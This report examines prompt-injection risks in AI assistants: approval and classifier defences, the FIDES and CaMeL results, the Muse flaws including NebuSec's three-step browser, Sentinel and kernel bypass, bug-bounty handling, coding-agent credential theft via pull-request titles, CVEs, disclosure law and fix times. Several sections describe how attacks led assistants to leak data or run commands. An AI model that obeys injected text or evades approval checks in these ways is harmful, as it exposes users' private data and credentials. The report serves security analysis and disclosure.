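Programming may be an unusually hard case, because most people can judge whether to email a named person more easily than they can judge a line of code. But a mail assistant can also ask for approval too often, and an attacker can choose an address that looks like a colleague's, which a user clearing an inbox in a hurry may not notice. Nobody has published a test of mail assistants comparable to the one for programming.

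Anthropic responded by having a classifier make most of these decisions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and did not get worse during long sessions. This seems a clear improvement for routine commands. It does not solve the original problem, though, because the classifier is also a trained model and the 89% was measured on a fixed set of commands.

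Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that users read the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike the approach, not because they notice a danger. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads any outside content, so a product could show the user that plan once instead of asking about every step.

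### Which tasks can be protected?

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the assistant needs to read outside content to decide what to do. The table compares the share of such tasks with the share of all tasks that a GPT-4o assistant completed when not under attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | Outside content decides the steps | Completed, ordinary assistant | Completed, ordinary assistant with rules | Completed, FIDES with rules |
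|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost 16 percentage points on workspace tasks, where the request nearly always determines the steps, and about 46 points on banking and Slack tasks, where it often does not. It lost 29 points on travel tasks, an exception to this pattern because few of them depend on outside content. GPT-4o often made mistakes when it had to work with names instead of the data itself. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

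Better models should therefore reduce the number of failed tasks, but some failures will remain because they happen when the defence works as intended. In many of the banking tasks, the assistant has to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the main model has read the file, FIDES blocks the payment because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise attribute most of the failures they saw to the assistant having to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

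Developers can already protect an assistant that summarises mail for its user, sends a named document to a named colleague or searches the calendar. The user's request determines the tools and the recipient, so the assistant never needs to take either from a stranger's text. The user may still get a false summary, but that alone cannot trigger an email or a payment.

Tasks with a limited choice are also manageable. If a user wants the assistant to add meeting requests to the calendar, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to whether an email contains one. It then extracts the date and participants separately. A malicious sender can still cause an unwanted calendar entry but cannot turn the answer into an instruction to forward the inbox. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the action, since an unwanted calendar entry does much less harm than an unwanted payment.

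The hard cases are open-ended requests such as "deal with my email" or "pay whatever is due", which also weakened PIGuard and SIEVE. A label can show that an invoice came from outside, but genuine invoices come from outside too. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured.

An assistant can still do much of the work in these cases if it stops before the step that cannot be undone. It can sort the invoices, compare each payee with earlier payments and prepare the transfers, then ask the user to confirm a short list of names and amounts. It can file and label mail without asking, because the user can reverse that. It should not follow emailed instructions to send money to a new payee, permanently delete mail or change a password. An assistant that does these things without asking is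 more convenient, but an attacker who fools it can use the same freedom.

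## What happened when Meta released an assistant with broad permissions?

Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can send email, book travel and spend money, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Its engineers assumed that attackers would sometimes fool the model and built ordinary software around it to limit the damage. Within eleven weeks, outside researchers had found at least three ways through or around that software. In the most serious case, a malicious web page could take a user's private chats without triggering an approval prompt. A security firm showed this in a laboratory demonstration and says Meta has fixed the flaws.

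### What users connect, and what protects it

Muse works through the accounts its users connect. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta's AI laboratory, mentions email, cars, homes and Meta's own Instagram and Facebook, and adds that Muse can write its own connectors for other services. On 17 September, Meta released a Mac app that can also read local files, messages, notes and calendars if the user allows it, according to Columbus (2026) in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. Columbus cites an estimate of 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days. Columbus also found no console where a company could see what its staff had linked, so some of those users may have connected work accounts without their employer noticing.

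In Meta's cloud, each user gets a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. Meta divides this machine into what Sheasha calls "two isolated security domains on one box". The assistant, its tools and the user's working files are in a container, an enclosed area with limited access to the rest of the machine. Meta keeps the passwords and access tokens for connected accounts outside the container because the assistant has to process strangers' text inside it.

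A process called Sentinel, also outside the container, controls everything the assistant sends out. To send an email, Muse makes a request without holding the real token for the mail account. Sentinel checks the request, prompts the user for approval if the action requires it, and adds the token as the request leaves the machine. The model cannot override Sentinel, so an attacker who manipulates the model should still be unable to steal the token or send data to a new destination unnoticed. Separate classifiers check what the model reads and writes for prompt injections.

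Muse has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Sentinel was meant to provide both. On launch day, Meta also opened Muse's bug bounty to everyone, offering up to $300,000 for a flaw and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

### Repairs before the launch

Meta had to make urgent repairs to the boundary around the virtual machines before it released Muse to the public. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which draws on internal posts and an anonymous Meta source, reports that engineers had found several flaws that could let a malicious user break out of a virtual machine. At least one could have exposed sensitive Meta databases. Several were in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines and were unrelated to the language model.

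Meta began a security push on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Its engineers reduced the assistant's access to the surrounding system and restricted the network addresses it could contact. Koebler's source felt Meta wanted quick fixes that would not delay the release, and called the results "half-baked protections". A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a major launch.

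The claim that the protections were inadequate rests on one anonymous source, which is thin evidence. The push is well established, because Meta executives described it in an internal post. They said it lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after people had started using Muse.

### The Mac flaw of 21 September

On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in the four-day-old Mac app and published code that exploited it. The app sends a user's dictation to a server for transcription. Wardle found that any program running under the user's account could change an undocumented setting and redirect the dictation to an attacker's server.

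The attacker could then capture the user's authentication token, which Muse uses to verify that a command comes from the account's owner. The redirected dictation also allowed prompt injection, according to Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026). This kind of injection is particularly hard to resist because the false text arrives as the user's own request, so training a model to treat emails and web pages as untrusted doesn't protect against it.

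An attacker who controlled the assistant could reach anything the user had allowed Muse to access, including files, the camera and the calendar. This access extended to the victim's other devices. Wardle obtained the location of a linked iPhone and made it scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. When he tried messaging, Muse prepared a draft but did not send it silently.

An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the victim first ran malicious code on the Mac, then pressed Muse's microphone button and dictated something. David Singleton of Meta therefore called the practical risk "quite low", in a statement quoted in *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026). In *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, Arntz (2026) agrees that the flaw could not compromise a clean Mac, but considers the first step far from impossible because criminals already trick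 Mac users into running malware. The phishing in such an attack would target the user rather than the assistant.

Singleton was right about how hard the attack was to start. But the risk also depends on what the attacker gains, and Muse made a successful infection more valuable. Ordinary malware has to find passwords, documents and chat histories separately, as Arntz points out, while Muse puts access to many of them behind one login.

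Meta removed the setting and released a fixed version of the app within a day. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 22 September in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that there was no patch yet, but Wardle confirmed the fix that same day.

### Was the bug-bounty report about the same flaw?

On 25 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse because an outside researcher had found a flaw. This was almost certainly a different flaw from Wardle's, despite the timing.

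The researcher reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, and it was "not previously disclosed", according to a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune (*Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, 2026). Wardle's flaw had been public for four days. The bug-bounty flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine in the cloud, including its emails and files. Wardle's was in the Mac app, and Columbus writes that it did not defeat the cloud protections.

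Meta at first rated the flaw reported through its bug bounty program SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels. Reuters does not describe the weakness or say what a victim would have had to do for the attack to work, and Meta did not immediately respond to its questions.

Meta changed the software after Wardle's disclosure, but the reports on the bug-bounty flaw show only that it changed the warnings. The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) also mentions stronger "safety protocols", but that phrase is too vague to show that Meta fixed the flaw. Meta may well have fixed it on its own servers without announcing it. If it did not, the new warning would protect people only if the attack depended on something they could avoid.

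### NebuSec's malicious web page

In October, Meta suspended chat sharing after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, a privacy flaw that involved no manipulation of the assistant, as Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reported. The next attack on the assistant itself became public on 20 November, when the security firm NebuSec published its laboratory demonstration. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, divides it into three steps:

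1. Muse opens a malicious page in its built-in browser and turns it into a PDF. A flaw in the browser lets the page run code inside the container.
2. The code sends the user's chats and stored memories to an outside server. Sentinel should block this or ask the user, but it misclassifies certain outgoing requests and no prompt appears.
3. The code exploits a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the rest of the virtual machine. This gives the attacker control of the whole machine, including the saved files, the stored credentials and Sentinel itself.

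The researchers could also alter the chats and memories, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). An altered memory could presumably keep influencing Muse's answers long after the visit to the page.

The attack needed no approval from the user, but Muse had to open the attacker's page. An ordinary request to research something online might lead it there. Cornelißen stresses that the attack used a browser flaw, not a prompt. Even a model that never obeyed a stranger's instructions would have been vulnerable. Developers therefore have to patch every tool that opens outside content, including one that only makes PDFs.

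NebuSec says that each of Muse's protections worked as designed. That is hard to reconcile with the second step, in which Sentinel miscategorized some requests. Perhaps NebuSec means that Sentinel followed its rules but the rules had a gap, as Copilot's link filter did in EchoLeak. Either way, private data left the machine without the check that Meta had promised.

NebuSec says it reported its findings to the Muse team and that the team fixed all the flaws before publication. Neither The Hacker News nor Cornelißen says when the flaws were reported or fixed, so it is unclear how long users were exposed. If NebuSec reported the flaws after the public launch, the fixes took less than eleven weeks. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented by 22 November. NebuSec also does not say whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes.

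### Each flaw and the protection it met

The table sets each flaw beside the protection that should have stopped it. NebuSec's attack appears twice because it defeated two protections.

| Flaw | Protection | Why it failed | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes found before launch | Boundary around each virtual machine | Flaws that included some in the underlying Linux software | Software, in a push that began on 27 August |
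| Wardle's Mac flaw | Token that ties commands to the account's owner | Other programs could redirect dictation and capture the token | Software, within a day of publication |
| Bug-bounty flaw | Boundary around the user's virtual machine | Not reported | Warnings; no reported software fix |
| NebuSec, theft of chats and memories | Sentinel and its approval prompts | Sentinel misclassified some outgoing requests | Software, according to NebuSec |
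| NebuSec, access to credentials | Container around the assistant | A flaw in the kernel it shared with the rest of the machine | Software, according to NebuSec |

### How much did separation and approvals help?

In its demonstration, NebuSec took over one user's virtual machine but did not break into the server running it or into other users' machines. The separation between users matters a great deal to Meta because without it, an attack on one user could become a mass breach. But the published accounts don't indicate how hard NebuSec tried to get further, and Meta's own engineers had found ways through that separation shortly before the launch.

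The same boundary does little to protect the victim, whose chats, files and credentials are all inside it. The container was meant to protect the most sensitive of these from a compromised assistant, but it shared a kernel with the credential store, so one kernel flaw exposed both the credentials and the process guarding them.

Cornelißen suggests moving the check on outgoing data to a different machine, where it would be harder to bypass. Developers could also give stored credentials short lifetimes and few rights, so that an attacker would get less even after a complete takeover. Neither Cornelißen nor The Hacker News reports that Meta has made such changes. Fixing the individual flaws would leave the shared kernel in place, and another flaw in it could have the same effect.

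The approvals failed differently from those in Claude Code, where people saw the prompts and accepted dangerous commands anyway. Muse's user never saw a prompt, so even a careful user could not have refused. An approval system depends on software to recognise which actions need approval, so an attacker who finds an action the software overlooks doesn't have to deceive the user.

The draft message in Wardle's test is more encouraging. The attacker already controlled the assistant, yet the message did not go out silently. A check on the final action can work however the attacker got in, as long as the attacker does not also control the software that performs the check. By the end of NebuSec's attack, the researchers controlled Sentinel, so that condition no longer held.

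These findings cover only one product, Muse, and only the flaws that researchers looked for and that became public. A popular new assistant with a $300,000 top reward attracts more scrutiny than an obscure one, so the number of findings doesn't mean Muse is less safe than its competitors. The findings also don't show how often a deceptive email would work on its model, because Wardle's attack began with malware, NebuSec's began with a browser flaw, and the starting point of the bug-bounty attack is unknown.

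The case suggests that the recommended protections don't fully solve the problem. Cornelißen notes that Muse is built much as experts now advise, with an isolated assistant, separate credentials and a controlled exit. These measures still made the attack harder. Without the container, the browser flaw alone might have been enough to reach the credentials, but NebuSec also needed a kernel flaw.

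## What do vendors do with a report, and whom do they tell?

The leading AI vendors now accept reports of prompt injection if the attack harms someone other than the attacker, but vendors handle these reports very differently. Anthropic rated one such flaw as critical, paid the researcher $100 and published no advisory. The firm that screens reports for Notion, a note-taking service, rejected one showing that Notion's assistant could leak private documents. Notion fixed the flaw only after the researchers had published it. Neither flaw has any known victims, and in such cases current laws let the vendor decide whether to tell users.

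A report about an AI assistant goes through the same steps as one about any other software. The vendor tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity, decides what to pay the reporter, fixes the flaw and decides whether to tell the public. Manipulation flaws fit this process badly because an attack may work only some of the time and the vendor usually can't remove the underlying weakness.

### Finding someone to tell

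Many AI companies give researchers no way to report a flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 vendors drawn from a market research firm's lists of AI products. At 96 of them (36%) they found nothing, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. They may have overlooked a few channels, but they searched at least three places for each company, so anyone else reporting a flaw would probably have missed the same ones.

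Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, though about half of the companies that make models did. Policies that mentioned AI were more likely than the others to tell researchers how soon to expect a response (65% against 31%) and to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (67% against 18%).

A vendor may still act on a report of an AI flaw even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention AI. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't, but the tool's developers fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, and they published an advisory about it. A researcher could not have predicted that response from the policy.

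It can also be unclear which company to tell. Suppose a travel site builds its assistant on another company's model, and malicious instructions in a hotel review take control of the assistant. The travel site can restrict the assistant's tools, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. An outsider may not know whose model the site uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the travel site either forward such reports or name the services they depend on and direct researchers to them.

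### What counts as a vulnerability

Vendors are most willing to accept an AI flaw when they define it by the damage it does. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, all nine that mentioned improper access to data put it in scope, and all eight that mentioned bypassing authorisation did the same. Vendors agreed less about attack techniques. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that addressed it (71%), and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). These numbers are small, and only about 4% of the 264 vendors had stated in writing that they would accept reports of prompt injection.

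The study also counted vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight wanted more evidence of harm, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five, including Meta, excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Four considered the risk low, including GitHub, which called it a trade-off between security and usability. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix such problems directly. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

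Some of these reasons are much weaker for indirect injection than for jailbreaks, because the attack goes beyond the attacker's own session and researchers can easily demonstrate the harm if private data arrives at their server.

The argument that the behaviour is normal is harder to answer, because an assistant is supposed to read strangers' text and take it into account. A vendor may therefore see no specific fault to repair. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* drew a similar distinction in early 2025 between security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature that Google should protect against large-scale misuse without necessarily disabling it.

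### The rules at five large vendors

Piao and colleagues followed policies up to August 2025, and some vendors have since become more welcoming. At that time, OpenAI was among those that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. It argued that these problems were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that covers prompt injection by third parties, even when a report doesn't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability.

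| Vendor | Manipulation flaws it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third-party text that makes an agent act harmfully or leak a user's data | The attack must work at least 50% of the time; jailbreaks count only in occasional private programmes |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval | No payment for attacks that affect only what the model writes |
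| Microsoft | Flaws in any of its online services | Often no payment if the attack affects only the attacker, or if Microsoft is already working on a broad remedy |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its agent tools and, separately, in the safety of its models | No payment in at least one case where it already knew of the flaw |
| Meta | Prompt injections in Muse that affect a user, for up to $130,000 | In its 2025 policy, no problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently |

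Google appears to reward reports according to an attack's effect, regardless of the technique. That would explain why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as out of scope while, according to heise online's *Google*, the company accepts injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. Google offers up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker alter a victim's account or data in a leading product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 for flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data. The maximum for especially dangerous attacks is $30,000, according to heise online. Google asks people to report problems with a model's output through the product itself, where there is no reward.

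This approach handles thefts well but can miss harm caused by what the model writes. If an email makes an assistant omit a bank's warning from a summary, Google would probably treat it as a content problem because only the model's output changes, even though the victim could lose money. Microsoft, however, has a severity category for attacks that manipulate a model's response without changing the model itself, which could cover a false summary.

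In December 2025, Microsoft also widened its programme to cover all its online services by default, including new ones from the day of release (Microsoft, 2025). Before that, each eligible product had its own list of what researchers could report.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

Reports of these attacks are hard to check because a language model may respond differently to the same email on the next attempt, whereas a conventional software flaw can usually be reproduced every time under the same conditions. OpenAI's 50% threshold makes checking easier. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 5% of the time, the chance is only about 23%, and the engineer may conclude that the researcher was mistaken.

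The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks, because a message that works on only 5% of assistants can still harm many people if an attacker sends it widely. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI says worked 50% of the time in testing, would barely have qualified.

Microsoft asks anyone reporting a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to include the conversation's ID. This presumably lets its engineers look up what the assistant did, even if they can't reproduce it. Researchers must also describe how they expected the system to behave, since there may be no written specification that settles whether a reply was wrong.

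Severity scores don't capture this uncertainty well. The scoring system most vendors use rates an attack's complexity as low or high but doesn't account for how often the attack succeeds. A manipulation that works once in twenty tries can therefore get the same score as one that always works.

Vendors may also disagree with researchers about whether a flaw is new. The weakness behind prompt injection has been public for years, so a vendor can regard almost any report as a variation on something it already knows. Microsoft's consumer Copilot programme typically pays nothing for reports about a type of flaw for which the company is already investigating a broad remedy. This saves Microsoft from paying for every rewording of one attack, but researchers have no obvious way to find out in advance what it is investigating.

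Willison (2026) described in July how a malicious website got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself. It later blocked the attack by stopping Claude's page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetched. Even if Anthropic already knew about the flaw, it was still open when the researchers found it, so their report may have been useful.

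This checking takes time, and AI-written reports have added to the work. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, the Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, stopped taking submissions in 2026 because it had received too many. Reports about AI products are not necessarily worse than others. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a change, similar to the rate across Google's whole programme.

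### Notion's rejected report

On 24 December 2025, the security company PromptArmor reported that Notion's assistant could leak the documents it was editing. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a job applicant's CV that contained hidden instructions and asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The assistant inserted an image whose web address contained the tracker's text, including salary expectations and comments on candidates. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, so the browser requested the image and sent the data before the user could answer.

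The data escaped through a fault in ordinary software, as in the last part of EchoLeak. Notion could fix the fault by waiting for the user's answer before saving the edit, and would not need to make the model harder to fool.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* includes a timeline of the company's report to Notion. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, received the report on Notion's behalf and asked the same day for a different format, which PromptArmor supplied immediately. On 29 December, PromptArmor learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion's own team contacted PromptArmor that day and had a fix running by that night.

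Notion said that HackerOne's staff had dealt with the report before it reached Notion. The quick repair makes this believable, since Notion acted within a day once its own engineers knew. But Notion was still responsible for how it received reports, and its users remained exposed for the nine days between the rejection and the fix. Publishing was also risky, because it described a working method while the flaw was still open. PromptArmor's timeline shows no attempt to contact Notion directly during those nine days, though after a formal rejection PromptArmor had no fix to wait for.

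The fix that Notion confirmed covered edits to documents. PromptArmor had also described a similar but more limited leak in the assistant that drafts messages in Notion Mail.

Notion had responded to an earlier warning about its AI agents in September 2025 by upgrading its detection systems to catch more kinds of injection, including those in file attachments, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). Better detection can make an attack less likely to start, but the upgrade did not block the attack that PromptArmor found three months later. PromptArmor did not focus on defeating Notion's scan of uploaded files, because an attacker could put the same instructions on a web page, which Notion did not appear to scan.

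### One kind of attack on three coding agents

In October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. This tool checks proposed code changes for security problems on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Outsiders can propose changes to many public projects, and Guan found that instructions in a proposal's title could make the tool run commands and publish the project's secret credentials. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then manipulated Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent in similar ways. Guan (2026) made all three findings public on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*.

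Anthropic first asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100, according to Lyons's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026). It also blocked one command that the attack had used. Guan thinks the attack would still work in principle with different text, because the assistant kept more tools than a code review needs. This is plausible, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

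Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's system prompt, but left its tools unchanged. This was a weak fix, because persistent attackers had gotten past such warnings almost every time in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

GitHub initially closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant risk and that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from the product's own code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft, which made it hard to argue that the behaviour was acceptable. GitHub reopened the case and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

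The payment for a flaw depends on what the vendor's bounty programme covers, not only on severity. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that Anthropic's bounty treats agent tools separately from model safety, which may explain a payment of only $100 for a critical flaw. Vendors don't generally pay less for AI flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes that Piao and colleagues found with public prices for such flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws, and four paid less.

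When Guan published, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions about this. Their other statements offer a partial defence. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It added a warning to the documentation that the tool should be used only on trusted changes, and advised projects to have a person approve outsiders' contributions before the tool runs. GitHub's default settings withhold a project's secrets when someone proposes a change from their own copy of the code, although some projects override this. The Copilot attack worked only if someone on the project assigned the attacker's request to the agent. Neither Guan nor Lyons reports that anyone used these attacks on a real project.

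### When users need a CVE

Guan objects to the silence mainly because of how it affects people who use old versions. A project on GitHub can "pin" a tool, which means specifying the exact version to run. Pinning protects the project from a faulty or malicious update, but the project also doesn't get a fix until someone changes the version. Guan told Lyons he knew for sure that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

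For these users, the public notice is an essential part of the fix. Without a CVE, a security team's scanner won't flag the old version, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains. The team also has nothing to track without an advisory. A new warning in the documentation helps people about to install the tool, but those who installed it a year ago have little reason to reread the instructions.

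Updating may not be enough, because a password or access key that an attacker has already copied keeps working until the owner replaces it. The attacker can also remove the most visible traces from the project's page. An advisory would give the owner a reason to check the logs and change the keys.

A CVE matters less for an assistant that runs entirely on the vendor's computers, because a server-side fix reaches every user at once. Microsoft publishes CVEs for some of these flaws anyway, as it did for EchoLeak. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces a CVE record from January 2026 with a severity of 9.3 and the label "Exclusively Hosted Service". Three more Copilot flaws received CVEs in May 2026, all marked as requiring no customer action, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*.

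A company can still learn from such a record that its data was at risk, and can then look for signs of theft or reconsider which files the assistant may read. But it needs more detail than these records tend to give. The summary of the January flaw is a single sentence about Copilot failing to check some input properly, which an attacker could use to disclose information. An administrator would also want to know when the exposure began and what a suspicious request would look like.

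Some users of hosted assistants also have to repair damage that remains after a server-side fix. NebuSec's attack on Muse could alter the assistant's stored memories, and fixing the browser flaw would not by itself restore them. Users who never heard about the attack would not know to check those memories.

Manipulation flaws can get CVEs. An earlier flaw in Claude Code, which let injected text leak information from a programmer's machine, became CVE-2025-55284, and Anthropic fixed it in June 2025 (Embrace The Red, *Claude Code*). The lack of a CVE in Guan's case therefore looks like a choice. Anthropic could argue that the attack broke no protection because it never promised that the tool in Guan's case would withstand injections, but that is hard to reconcile with its own rating of 9.4. GitHub's silence is also hard to explain, because its owner, Microsoft, assigns CVEs to Copilot flaws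 that customers can do nothing about.

### Which laws require a notice?

Several laws can force a company to report a security problem. They differ mainly in what has to happen first.

| Law | In force | What triggers it | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 2018 | A breach of personal data | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
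| US state data-breach laws | In all 50 states | Typically, an outsider obtaining certain personal data | The people affected, and often the state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
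| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Since 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Authorities and affected users |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | From 11 December 2027 | A vulnerability for which the maker has released a security update | The public |

A manipulation flaw with no known victims almost certainly triggers none of the duties now in force.

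Data-breach laws apply once someone has lost control of personal data. That happened in the Instagram takeovers, so Meta wrote to the attorneys general of Nebraska and Maine. In a typical demonstration, a researcher steals made-up data from a test account, so no personal data leaks and these laws don't apply. Under the GDPR, a company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the data belongs to a business customer, the vendor must tell that customer, who then deals with the regulator.

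These duties depend on the vendor finding out about the breach. A manipulated assistant may send stolen data through the user's own account, so the theft can look like ordinary use. A vendor that never searches its logs for signs of a newly reported attack may truthfully say it knows of no victims.

The two AI laws, the AI Act and SB 53, set a much higher threshold. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. A large theft of private messages might fall into the last category, but a flaw that has harmed nobody would not. SB 53 is even less applicable. Its critical safety incidents involve deaths or injuries, a catastrophic risk becoming real, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. The law defines catastrophic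 risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires the developer to notify the users of a manipulated assistant.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it deals with vulnerabilities directly. It covers software supplied commercially in the EU, along with any remote processing the software needs to work. An assistant's phone or desktop app could bring part of the vendor's cloud service within the law, while a service that runs only on a website may fall outside it. A maker that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. But a vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a researcher's demonstration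 doesn't provide that.

The duties that begin in December 2027 apply even if a flaw has harmed no one. Makers will have to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports and have a policy for coordinated disclosure, which many of the 96 vendors without a channel would currently fail to do. Once a security update is available, they will also have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to update. A flaw like the one in Claude Code Security Review would then probably need a public notice, if the free tool counts as a commercial product.

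## How long do fixes take?

In seven published cases with usable dates, vendors took between one day and about eight months to fix a flaw that let outsiders manipulate an AI assistant. The median was 81 days, slightly less than is usual for ordinary software. But several of the fixes blocked only the attack route researchers had reported. Researchers leaked data from ChatGPT again less than two months after OpenAI fixed the first flaw, and Microsoft took almost a year to deal with two similar flaws in the consumer version of Copilot.

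### Ten flaws and their dates

Each wait in the table runs from the day a researcher told the vendor about the flaw to the day the vendor fixed it. Where the exact day is unknown, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible wait. The table includes EchoLeak and the flaws in Notion's assistant and Muse's Mac app for comparison. It leaves out Guan's three cases because the vendors' repairs were partial and have no exact dates.

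| Flaw | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | Not stated | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90–150 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | 3 September 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | 44–53 |
| Reprompt (consumer Copilot) | 31 August 2025 | Not stated | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 |
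| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | December 2025 | Not stated | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 |
| Image leak (Notion) | 24 December 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 | 14 |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Not stated | By 4 June 2026 | By 15 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unknown |
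| File attack (Atlassian Rovo) | 23 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | Still open on 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Open after 74 |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian Rovo) | Not stated | Not stated | 8 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Unknown |
| Dictation flaw (Muse for Mac) | 21 September 2026 | Not stated | 22 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 1 |

Seven rows have both a report date and a fix date, and the median time between the two is 81 days. Three rows have uncertain dates, but the median is the same whichever of the possible dates are correct.

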